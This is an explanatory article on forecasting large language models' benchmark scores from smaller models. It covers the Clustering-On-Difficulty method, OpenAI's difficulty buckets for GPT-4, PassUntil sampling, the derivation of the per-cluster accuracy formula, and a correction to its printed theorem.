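# Forecasting benchmark scores by clustering questions that scale alike

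## What is being forecast, and why one curve may not be enough

Benchmark forecasting means estimating how well a large language model will score on a test before anyone has trained the model. Developers train much smaller models on the same recipe, score each one on the test, and extend the trend to the larger model. In one family of methods, the forecaster groups questions on which success changes similarly with scale, forecasts only the groups with a usable trend, and converts the result into a score for the whole test. The fullest example is Clustering-On-Difficulty (COD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company ByteDance introduced in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025).

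The main motive for forecasting benchmark scores is cost. Developers already use forecasts of this general kind to guide decisions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*. A reliable forecast of test scores would also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

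### Compute, loss and accuracy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The largest model in Delphi, an open series from the Marin project, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. For this model, the formula gives $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, close to the nominal $10^{23}$ on the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

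A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls with compute along a power law:

$$L(C) = \alpha C^{-\beta} + \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, $\alpha$ sets the size of the removable part, and $\beta$ sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. With $\beta = 0.05$ (an invented value), ten times more compute multiplies the removable part by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. Each further tenfold increase does the same, and this regularity makes extrapolation attractive. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain how the formula follows from one with separate terms for parameters and data, provided the developer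 splits each compute budget optimally between the two.

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. The Marin team registered a prediction in advance for the final loss of its largest Delphi model, using 300 times less compute than the run itself, and came within 0.2%. But the small models used to make a forecast need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 training configurations per model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256.

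But most people care about how well a model answers questions, not about its loss. A benchmark measures this with a fixed set of items, each a question with its own scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 school-level math word problems, and an answer counts only if the final number is correct.

Accuracy also has limits that loss lacks. Its floor is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on a four-option test and close to zero on a test with free-form answers. Its ceiling is at most 100%, and ambiguous questions may lower it. Any curve of accuracy against compute therefore has to rise from the floor and level off towards the ceiling. COD's formula does this by building on the power law for loss. Near the floor, accuracy can stay flat while the model improves. For the Delphi models below roughly $10^{21}$ FLOPs, Marin reports accuracy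 near chance even where the probabilities behind the answers steadily improve.

The score also depends on how the evaluator draws answers from the model. In greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each item gets one answer and a score of 0 or 1. The evaluator can instead sample many answers at random according to the model's probabilities and record the pass rate, the share that are correct. For example, on an item with a one-token answer, a small model might give the right token a probability of 30% and one wrong token 40%, while a larger model gives them 45% and 35%. The greedy score jumps from 0 to 1 between the two models, while the expected pass rate rises from 30% to 45%.

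Pass rates therefore carry more information about a weak model, and Xu and colleagues estimate them by sampling 100 answers per item from each small model. Even 100 samples can miss a very low pass rate. A model with a true 0.5% chance of solving an item has about a 61% probability of failing all 100 attempts, which makes the item indistinguishable from one the model could never solve.

### Scores that sit at the floor and then climb

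Researchers speak of emergence when a score stays near the floor on small models and then climbs well above it on larger ones, a rise that nobody would have predicted by extending the earlier trend. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from the scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues got much smoother curves on arithmetic by giving partial credit, but Berti and colleagues cite several later results in which jumps remained under smoother measures.

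The dispute matters less for forecasting, because a developer who wants to predict the ordinary, all-or-nothing score still has to start from small models that score near zero. Such scores are compatible with almost any later rise. Every Delphi model below $10^{22}$ FLOPs scores between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the $10^{23}$ model scores 25.9%. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the models up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs, its forecast for the largest model was 12 percentage points too low. Forecasts can also be too high. For the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a curve through the two smallest models gave close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

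### Three groups behind one average

A benchmark can be hard to forecast even when its overall score is well above the minimum and rising smoothly. In the invented example below, two benchmarks each have three equal groups of items. In the first benchmark, models have already solved one group, are improving on another and still score zero on the third. In the second, models improve on all three groups together.

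| Accuracy (%) at training compute of | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark: solved group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First benchmark: improving group | 6 | 36 | 66 | 96 |
| First benchmark: group at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **First benchmark: average** | **35.3** | **45.3** | **55.3** | **65.3** |
| Second benchmark: easy group | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
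| Second benchmark: medium group | 36 | 46 | 56 | 66 |
| Second benchmark: hard group | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| **Second benchmark: average** | **35.3** | **45.3** | **55.3** | **65.3** |

The two averages are identical at all four levels and rise ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. Anyone who sees only the averages has to make the same forecast for both benchmarks, and the obvious forecast for $10^{24}$ FLOPs is 75.3%.

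That forecast is reasonable for the second benchmark, since every group has room to gain another ten points. It is almost certainly wrong for the first, because the whole rise so far came from the improving group, which has only four points left to gain. If the group at zero stays there, the average stops at 66.7%. If that group reaches 60% at the next level, the average rises to 86.7%. The same four averages are therefore consistent with a plateau, steady growth or a sharp rise.

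The group curves show that the old source of growth on the first benchmark is nearly exhausted, which can't be seen in the average. But they don't show whether or when scores on the zero group will start to rise, so any method that works with groups needs another way to handle those items.

Real benchmarks do contain such mixtures. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that answer questions about images, varying both model size and image size. They followed each question through each of five model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories. The models were right more than 90% of the time on average in 20.0% of these trajectories, less than 20% of the time in 30.7%, and somewhere in between in 49.4%. From the quarter of settings that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average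 of 0.239 for the in-between trajectories and 0.014 for the low-scoring ones. Among the low-scoring trajectories, 32.1% gained more than 0.05 and 27.8% lost more than 0.05. The parallel is looser than these percentages suggest, because the compute here is used to run models rather than train them, and the cut-offs depend on a question's average accuracy rather than the shape of its curve.

Scores on different groups of questions can also move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the MMLU benchmark's 14,042 multiple-choice questions into ten difficulty levels and examined 56 language models. On hard questions, performance first fell with compute and later recovered. On easy questions, it rose, dipped and rose again. The early movements roughly cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat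 until the easy questions began their second rise. On this account, averaging across questions produces part of what looks like sudden emergence.

Xu and colleagues found similar differences with their own models on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. They picked three clusters of items at random and found that the curves of accuracy against compute varied markedly between them. They argue that a single formula fits the whole benchmark poorly because items differ in how much compute it takes before accuracy starts to improve, how steeply it then climbs, and where it levels off.

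Not every badly behaved curve can be blamed on a mixture of items. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 test tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). The other tasks were noisy, trendless or non-monotonic, got worse with scale, or improved abruptly. Even on the same task, changing the experimental setup sometimes changed the shape of the trend. Grouping items can separate trends that the average blends together, but it can't help when the measurements contain no trend.

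### The clustering approach in four steps

COD has four steps, and other methods of this type would need some version of each.

1. **Cluster.** The forecaster lists each item's pass rates on the small models, from the smallest model to the largest, as that item's difficulty vector, and puts items with similar vectors into the same cluster.
2. **Fit and filter.** The forecaster fits a curve of accuracy against compute to each cluster and keeps only the extrapolatable clusters, whose curves rise clearly and have a high enough ceiling; the items in them form the predictable subset.
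3. **Extrapolate.** The forecaster reads each remaining curve at the large model's training compute and averages the results, giving each cluster a weight proportional to its number of items.
4. **Map to the full benchmark.** The forecaster converts accuracy on the predictable subset into accuracy on the whole benchmark, using a smooth rising function fitted to models whose scores on both are already known.

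On the first invented benchmark, only the improving group would remain after the second step. The solved group shows no growth to fit, and before clustering, COD sets aside items that no small model solves. The forecast for the whole benchmark would then have to be based on a third of its items. This is the approach's largest risk, since it works only if accuracy on the predictable subset is closely tied to accuracy on the other items. Xu and colleagues expect such a tie because the two sets usually contain the same types of question, which is plausible but should be checked on each benchmark.

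The literature on this exact approach is small and rests largely on the COD paper by Xu and colleagues, which first appeared in February 2025 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In its overview of forecasting methods, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites only that paper for clustering that isolates predictable items. In related work, Wu and Lo forecast easy and hard questions separately, but they divide questions by difficulty into groups of equal size. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes items through estimated parameters such as difficulty instead of clustering their trajectories. The evidence for the full four-step procedure comes mainly from one company's models and in-house training data, and the headline result, a mean forecast error of 1.55 percentage points over eight benchmarks, is for a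 single large model.

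## Earlier forecasts: difficulty buckets for GPT-4 and a curve for every question

Forecasters grouped questions by difficulty before COD. OpenAI did so in 2023 for GPT-4, and later that year a team led from Tsinghua University fitted a separate curve to every question. Both teams trained a series of small models for the purpose, using the same methods at every size, so they didn't have to separate the effect of scale from differences in data or design.

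### Six buckets of programming problems

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and an answer counts as correct only if the code passes all the unit tests. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and split the other 149 into six difficulty buckets, based on how well smaller models had done on them. It registered its forecasts before GPT-4 had finished training and used only information available before training started. The small models behind the forecasts each used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

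The fitted formula was a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

$P$ is a bucket of problems, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over that bucket, $C$ is training compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants estimated from the small models. As an invented example, suppose that $k = 0.1$ and that a small model has a pass rate of 25% on every problem in the bucket. The left-hand side is then 1.39. Increasing compute by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this by $10^{-0.3}$, or about one half, which gives 0.69 and a pass rate of 50%.

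This formula has no ceiling below 100%, so it implies that a large enough model would solve every problem in the group every time. It also fails if any problem's pass rate is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which makes the whole average infinite. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large sampling budget.

OpenAI plotted only the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's result was very close to the forecast. It reports that the forecasts for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. A formula that approaches 100% would produce such an error if a few easy problems had ambiguous descriptions or faulty tests, but this is only a guess.

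Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the exercise, because the company did not publish the small models' parameter counts, GPT-4's training compute, the number of answers sampled per problem, the list of problems in each bucket or the fitted constants. Berti and colleagues also describe the method as undisclosed. OpenAI gave no forecast for HumanEval as a whole, which is Xu and colleagues' main complaint. In COD's terms, OpenAI grouped the problems and extrapolated each group, but had no step for converting the results into a score that included the 15 problems it had dropped.

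It is also unclear how much the buckets contributed. The nearest thing to an outside test comes from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, who tried a similar law on Pythia, an open series of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 128 randomly chosen GSM8K problems and did not group them. Their formula for a single attempt per problem was

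$$-\log(\text{average pass rate}) = E_0 + C_0 C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E_0$, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Here the averaging comes before the logarithm, so a few unsolved problems do no harm. The constant $E_0$ allows for a ceiling below 100%.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve to models trained with less compute and used it to forecast the model trained with the most, varying the compute limit for the models in the fit. The forecasts became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI's forecast spanned a gap at least ten times wider. Even within the reliable range, the relative error on the logarithmic scale levelled off at about 10%, which for a true pass rate of 5% means a forecast of either 3.7% or 6.7%.

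The fitted ceiling is also hard to believe. With one attempt per problem, the fitted $E_0$ is about 2, which caps the average pass rate at roughly 14% however much compute goes into training. The largest Delphi model already exceeds that cap with 25.9% on GSM8K, though with different training data and a different scoring method.

This doesn't prove that the buckets made the difference for GPT-4. The two studies used different benchmarks, and many of the Pythia measurements came from checkpoints saved partway through training. OpenAI may just have had a better-controlled series of models. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open which ways of selecting or grouping problems improve a forecast, and recommend testing this separately in later work.

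### Sampling until an answer passes

OpenAI left out problems that small models could not solve. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead tried to measure how often small models solve such problems. In their procedure, PassUntil, the evaluator samples answers to a problem one at a time, checks each one, and stops at the $r$-th correct answer. If that takes $K$ samples, the estimated pass rate is $r/K$.

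Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2 and capped $K$ at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on their other tests. With $r = 2$, an item the model solves 20% of the time needs about ten samples, and one it solves 0.01% of the time needs about 20,000. Most of the sampling therefore goes to hard items, for which a small fixed number of samples would usually include no correct answers.

The ratio $r/K$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate under which the observed number of samples is most probable. It is biased upwards because early successes raise the estimate by more than late ones lower it. When successes are rare and $r = 2$, the estimates average almost twice the true rate, and the bias is worse with $r = 1$. Measuring the small models and the target in the same way should cancel part of the bias.

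For the forecasts, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. One series learned from code alone and the other from a mixture of code and general text. They fitted curves to the six smaller models in a series and forecast the seventh, using

$$\text{pass rate}(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponential form comes from multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a correct answer, on the assumption that the loss on each token falls as a power of model size. For a single item, this is OpenAI's law with model size in place of compute. The fitting is simple, because a plot of $\log(-\log(\text{pass rate}))$ against $\log N$ should be a straight line.

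Hu and colleagues applied the formula in two ways. For the dataset-level fit, they averaged the pass rates over the whole test and fitted one curve to the averages. For the per-item fit, they fitted a curve to each item, used it to forecast that item's pass rate at the target size, and averaged the forecasts.

The tests were HumanEval and small samples from Date Understanding, which asks models to work out dates, and Emoji Movie, which asks them to name a film from a string of emojis. Hu and colleagues first removed items that would distort very low scores. They dropped 9 of the 50 Emoji Movie items because the titles were common words, such as "it", that a weak model might produce by accident, and 3 of the 50 Date Understanding items because they required no reasoning about dates.

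The table shows the results for the models with 2.4 billion parameters, with relative errors in brackets.

| Test | Training data | Measured pass rate | Dataset-level forecast | Per-item forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21.3%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
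| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (−8.7%) | 0.311% (+19.3%) |

The per-item forecast was much more accurate than the single curve on three of the four tests, but on Emoji Movie its error was more than twice as large.

Hu and colleagues' headline result is the per-item forecast in the first row, which deviates by 0.05%. That is a relative error on a pass rate of about 6%, so the absolute gap is 0.003 percentage points. Changing the pass rate on one of the 164 problems by half a percentage point would shift the average by that much. Some of the closeness must therefore be luck, and the other three rows, with relative errors between 1.7% and 19.3%, are a better guide to the method's accuracy.

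All eight forecasts in the table fall within one percentage point of the measured score, but errors this small mean little for scores so close to zero. A forecast of zero on Date Understanding would have missed by only 0.35 points. The errors therefore can't usefully be compared with COD's mean error of 1.55 points.

The extrapolation was also short. The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters, so the target was 1.6 times as large and used about 2.5 times as much compute. The six fitted models covered a roughly 1,800-fold range of compute. OpenAI had to project its curves across a gap of at least 1,000-fold. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test much larger models, such as ones with 10 billion parameters or more.

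### One item per cluster

Per-item fitting takes grouping to its limit, with a single item in each cluster. No differences between items remain for an average to hide. Hu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with pass rates on two HumanEval problems:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 24 (easy) | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
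| Problem 20 (hard) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, problem 24 contributes about half a percentage point to the HumanEval average, a large share of a score that was only 4% to 6% even at 2.4 billion. That contribution can grow by only another quarter before the problem's pass rate reaches 100%. Problem 20 has barely started to improve, and its gains are almost invisible in the average. Fitting a separate curve to each problem allows a forecast in which progress slows on problem 24 and speeds up on problem 20.

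A single hard item provides very little data. Problem 20 has only three non-zero readings for fitting a curve with two constants, and those readings are imprecise. All the published values for these two problems are whole multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that each comes from 1,600 samples. If so, the first non-zero reading for problem 20 represents a single correct answer. A curve through the problem's first two non-zero readings gives a forecast of 0.9% at 2.4 billion parameters, while a curve through the last two gives 2.1%.

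One non-zero reading isn't enough to determine an item's curve. For hard items without enough readings, Hu and colleagues used the model's loss on the correct answer, which can be measured even when no sampled answer passes. They estimated the relation between loss and pass rate from the easier items, extrapolated each hard item's loss to the target size, and converted the result into a pass rate. The forecasts for hard items are therefore not purely per-item, since they rely on a relation fitted to easier ones. That relation is also imprecise, because items with the same loss can have different pass rates. Hu and colleagues regard the loss as a practical aid that would be unnecessary if they could sample every item until it passed.

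Thin data may also explain the miss on Emoji Movie. A model would average 0.26% over 41 items if it solved one of them about 11% of the time and never solved the others. One or two badly extrapolated curves could therefore account for the whole error. Hu and colleagues don't say which items caused it.

Larger groups average out some of this noise but may mix items that behave differently. OpenAI's buckets held about 25 problems on average. COD also uses groups of intermediate size, and Xu and colleagues set a minimum cluster size to reduce fluctuations in the measured accuracy.

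Better measurement does not help if the formula doesn't match how performance improves with model size. Hu and colleagues also examined eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting a date with exclamation marks between its parts. On five, they report that improvement sped up with model size in a way the formula can't reproduce, so a curve fitted to small models would underestimate the performance of larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

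Hu and colleagues show that if a task requires several steps to all go right, and every step follows their formula, growth slows down relative to the curve. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits performance on the whole task. Multi-step tasks are a common explanation for sudden improvement, but they suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it had twice as many constants to adjust, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

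A simpler explanation for some of the apparent acceleration could be that the tasks mix items that improve at different rates. An average over such items can speed up because the fast-improving ones come to dominate it. Hu and colleagues did not test this. They fitted these tasks only at the dataset level, on the grounds that each one tests a single skill and its items probably differ little in difficulty.

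PassUntil also needs many samples. With a cap of 10,000 per problem, one pass through HumanEval requires up to 1.64 million generated programs for each model, compared with 16,400 at COD's rate of 100 per problem. Xu and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive and point out that PassUntil forecasts only the pass rate of sampled answers, not the score under greedy decoding.

PassUntil also can't be used on multiple-choice tests, because it requires a test on which random guessing scores zero. Otherwise, lucky guesses can hide the small gains it is meant to detect.

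## The curve fitted to each cluster, and why similar items are needed

After sorting items into clusters, COD fits the same formula to each one. It gives the cluster's expected accuracy $y$ at training compute $C$:

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

The forecaster estimates the constants $g$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately for each cluster. When $g$ and $c$ are zero, the formula has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues fitted to model size. Xu and colleagues derive the full formula from the power law for loss. The derivation works only if the items in a cluster have similar difficulty, which is their theoretical reason for clustering.

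### From answer loss to accuracy

Take an item with exactly one correct answer, which the model has to give straight away. The probability $p$ that the model produces this answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The answer loss $\ell$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of the same probabilities, so

$$p = e^{-\ell}$$

If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the answer loss is 1.05 and the model gets the item right 35% of the time. Answer loss is summed over tokens rather than averaged like training loss, so long answers tend to have higher losses.

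Next, Xu and colleagues assume that the average answer loss over a group of items follows a power law in compute:

$$\bar{\ell}(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

This doesn't follow from the power law for training loss, which describes loss on ordinary text, not on the correct answers to a few test questions. Hu and colleagues had to assume that all the tokens in an answer improve at the same rate, and that their losses eventually fall to zero, to get a simple curve from their power laws for individual tokens. COD keeps the constant $c$ for loss that never goes away.

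Substituting the average loss into $p = e^{-\ell}$ gives an average pass rate of $e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$. This is exact only if every item has the same loss.

The last step accounts for guessing. Suppose the model solves a question with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, with probability $g$ of being right. Its expected accuracy is then $p + (1-p)g$, which equals $g + (1-g)p$. Replacing $p$ with the exponential gives COD's formula.

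### What the four constants do

The constant $g$ is the floor, the accuracy of a model with no relevant ability. The constant $c$ determines the ceiling. As compute grows without limit, $aC^{-b}$ shrinks to zero and accuracy approaches $g + (1-g)e^{-c}$. With $g = 0.1$ and $c = 0.1$, the ceiling is 91%. A larger $a$ moves the rise to higher levels of compute, and a larger $b$ makes it steeper.

The table shows an invented cluster with that floor and ceiling, and with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$, where $C$ is in units of $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

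| Training compute (FLOPs) | $10^{19}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.2% | 14.1% | 28.1% | 48.3% | 65.8% | 77.4% |

Accuracy rises slowly at first, then by up to 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, then more slowly again. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that approaches its ceiling more gradually than it leaves its floor. It is always steepest where $aC^{-b} = 1$, when accuracy has covered $1/e$, or 37%, of the distance from floor to ceiling (about 40% accuracy in this example). Below that point growth is still speeding up, so the small models' scores are little help in estimating the ceiling.

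### Why averaging unlike items causes trouble

A cluster's accuracy is the average of $e^{-\ell}$ over its items. The power law for loss gives something else, $e$ raised to minus the average loss. Because the exponential function is convex, the true average is always at least as large, and the gap grows as the items become less alike. Two invented pairs of items show how much this can matter:

| Answer losses | Pass probabilities | True average accuracy | Accuracy from the average loss | Gap |
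|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.607 and 0.223 | 0.415 | 0.368 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 and 5 | 0.905 and 0.007 | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.378 |

The shortcut of estimating accuracy from the average loss is off by about 5 percentage points for the items with losses of 0.5 and 1.5. For the items with losses of 0.1 and 5, it gives 8% when the true accuracy is 46%, because the very hard item greatly raises the average loss without lowering accuracy on the easy item.

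COD fits the formula directly to accuracies without measuring answer losses, so the constants can compensate for some of the gap. The risk is that the curve fits the small models well for the wrong reason. In the next example, every fourfold increase in compute halves the answer loss on both an easy and a hard item.

| Relative compute | Easy item | Hard item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
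| 4 | 67.0% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| 64 | 90.5% | 0.7% | 45.6% |
| 256 | 95.1% | 8.2% | 51.7% |
| 1,024 | 97.5% | 28.7% | 63.1% |
| 4,096 | 98.8% | 53.5% | 76.1% |

Each item follows COD's formula exactly, with no floor and a ceiling of 100%. Suppose a forecaster sees only the averages for the three smallest models. The formula fits them almost perfectly with $g = 0$, $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.69$, which implies a ceiling of 50%. The forecast at 4,096 units of compute is 49%, but the true value is 76%. In the average, a hard item that hasn't started to improve looks the same as a permanent ceiling. A curve fitted to the easy item alone would have forecast that item correctly.

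*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark paper that studies how scores rise with time instead of training compute, gives a similar condition. It analyzes a different S-shaped curve, the log-sigmoid, which has a midpoint and a speed for each task. The average over many tasks settles into a single log-sigmoid if the midpoints and speeds are concentrated around shared values and the starting scores line up on average. Clustering can create this concentration when the benchmark as a whole lacks it.

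When a benchmark's items are alike, there should be less to gain from modelling them individually or in groups. *Item Response Scaling Laws* gives this as the reason its item-level method doesn't consistently beat ordinary scaling laws on certain benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, the items were nearly uniform in both difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones.

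OpenAI's law for GPT-4 avoids the averaging gap because it averages the logarithms of the pass rates. If each item has a single answer, the negative logarithm of its pass rate is its answer loss, so the average needs no conversion. The gap returns when someone wants an ordinary score, because undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the pass rates. For two items with losses of 0.1 and 5, the geometric mean is 7.8%, while the score is 45.6%.

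### The error in the printed theorem

Xu and colleagues know about the averaging gap and include a correction for it in their theorem. Leaving out a remainder term, the printed result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = g + (1-g)\left(e^{-aC^{-b}-c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\right)$$

The paper mistakenly defines $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as the mean and variance of the items' answer losses. The lemma behind the correction is about the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means of positive numbers, which here are the pass probabilities. Their arithmetic mean is the true average accuracy, and their geometric mean is $e$ raised to minus the average loss. So $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ should be the mean and variance of the pass probabilities.

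The two versions give very different corrections:

| Answer losses | True gap | Correction as printed, from losses | Correction from pass probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 and 5 | 0.378 | 1.177 | 0.221 |

For losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25, so the printed correction is 0.125, more than twice the true gap. The repaired version, which uses pass probabilities, comes close to the true gap. For losses of 0.1 and 5, the printed correction would raise accuracy above 125%. The repaired version falls well short of the true gap for these losses, because the lemma is an approximation for numbers that are close together.

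The printed correction also scales wrongly as items get harder. It doubles when every loss doubles, but on items that a model almost never solves, both averages are close to zero, so there is almost no gap to correct.

This error in the printed theorem doesn't affect COD's forecasts, because the fitted formula omits the correction. Omitting it is justified when items are similar, because the correction is then small, and this is also true of the repaired version. The repaired version supports COD's clustering even better, because it contains the variance of the items' pass rates, and COD groups items by pass rate.

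Items with similar pass rates on small models can differ more as compute increases. If two items have pass rates of 1% and 5%, and more compute divides both answer losses by four, their pass rates become 32% and 47%, so the gap grows from 4 points to about 16. Their average pass rate is then 39.5%, and the pass rate calculated from their average loss is 38.7%. The shortcut therefore works well for this pair, and a cluster can include items that differ moderately.

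### One answer, no reasoning

Most real benchmarks break at least one of the derivation's other assumptions. The first step assumes that each question has a single correct answer, which can be tokenized in only one way. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so the probability of any particular program is a poor guide to the chance that the model's code will pass the tests. Even a short numerical answer can be ambiguous, since, as Hu and colleagues point out, "123" can be one, two or three tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer. For such reasons they consider it generally infeasible to derive a pass rate from the token probabilities of a reference solution, but their own formula assumes that one sequence dominates all the others.

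The model must also answer without reasoning first. On mathematics problems, evaluators usually let a model write out its working (a chain of thought) before answering. The pass rate is then the sum of the probabilities of every chain of thought that could lead to the right answer. Any single chain is improbable. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 95%, the probability of that exact solution is 0.6%, even if the model usually solves the problem with differently worded solutions.

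Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential relation between answer loss and pass rate may not hold when a question has more than one valid answer or line of reasoning. They report that COD still forecasts reasonably well in such cases, but say their theory doesn't adequately explain why.

Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues offer a possible explanation. For GSM8K and the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, they calculated the probability that each Pythia model assigned to the worked solutions supplied with the problems, and averaged it over the problems. They then related this average, $G$, to the pass rate:

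$$-\log(\text{average pass rate}) = \xi_0 + K_0\,[-\log G]^{\kappa}$$

If each problem had only one acceptable solution, the average pass rate with a single attempt would equal $G$, with $\xi_0 = 0$, $K_0 = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$. Schaeffer and colleagues had to fit these constants instead. On GSM8K, the points still lay visibly closer to this curve than to their curve based on compute. The estimated constants were also unusually stable, and barely changed when the fit used only models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, the exponent $\kappa$ was stable over only about a 100-fold range.

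Schaeffer and colleagues find the close relation surprising because the supplied solution is probably just one of exponentially many valid ones. If the relation holds more widely, COD's formula could work for chain-of-thought tests even though the derivation fails there. If $-\log G$ falls with compute as a pure power law, raising it to the power $\kappa$ gives another power law, so the pass rate would again follow COD's curve, with $\xi_0$ in the role of $c$. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in COD's clusters.

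### From probability to a score

The derivation treats accuracy as a linear function of the probability of the correct answer. This is right for sampled answers to free-form questions, where the two are equal on average, but wrong under greedy decoding, where an item's score can only be 0 or 1.

Multiple-choice tests cause a related problem when the evaluator takes the most probable listed option as the model's answer. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 20% and that of the strongest wrong option from 8% to 25%. The loss on the correct answer falls, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on the wrong options as a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, based on experiments with five model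 families and twelve benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues leave out tests with this kind of scoring because it violates their assumptions. In an earlier version of the paper, they justified this by noting that more and more benchmarks use chain-of-thought prompts, but the derivation doesn't cover those prompts either.

COD includes multiple-choice questions for which the model has to write out its choice, and the guessing floor doesn't fit well with the rest of the derivation for these questions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options picks the right one 25% of the time. If this 25% counts as $p$ and the formula then adds a floor of $g = 0.25$, the expected accuracy comes out at 44%. To avoid counting guesses twice, $p$ has to mean the probability that the model knows the answer, which is no longer $e^{-\ell}$. The fitted curve can avoid this problem, since a large enough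 $a$ makes the exponential term negligible for small models. But $g$ is then better understood as a practical addition to the formula than as a consequence of the theory.

### Removing the floor and the ceiling

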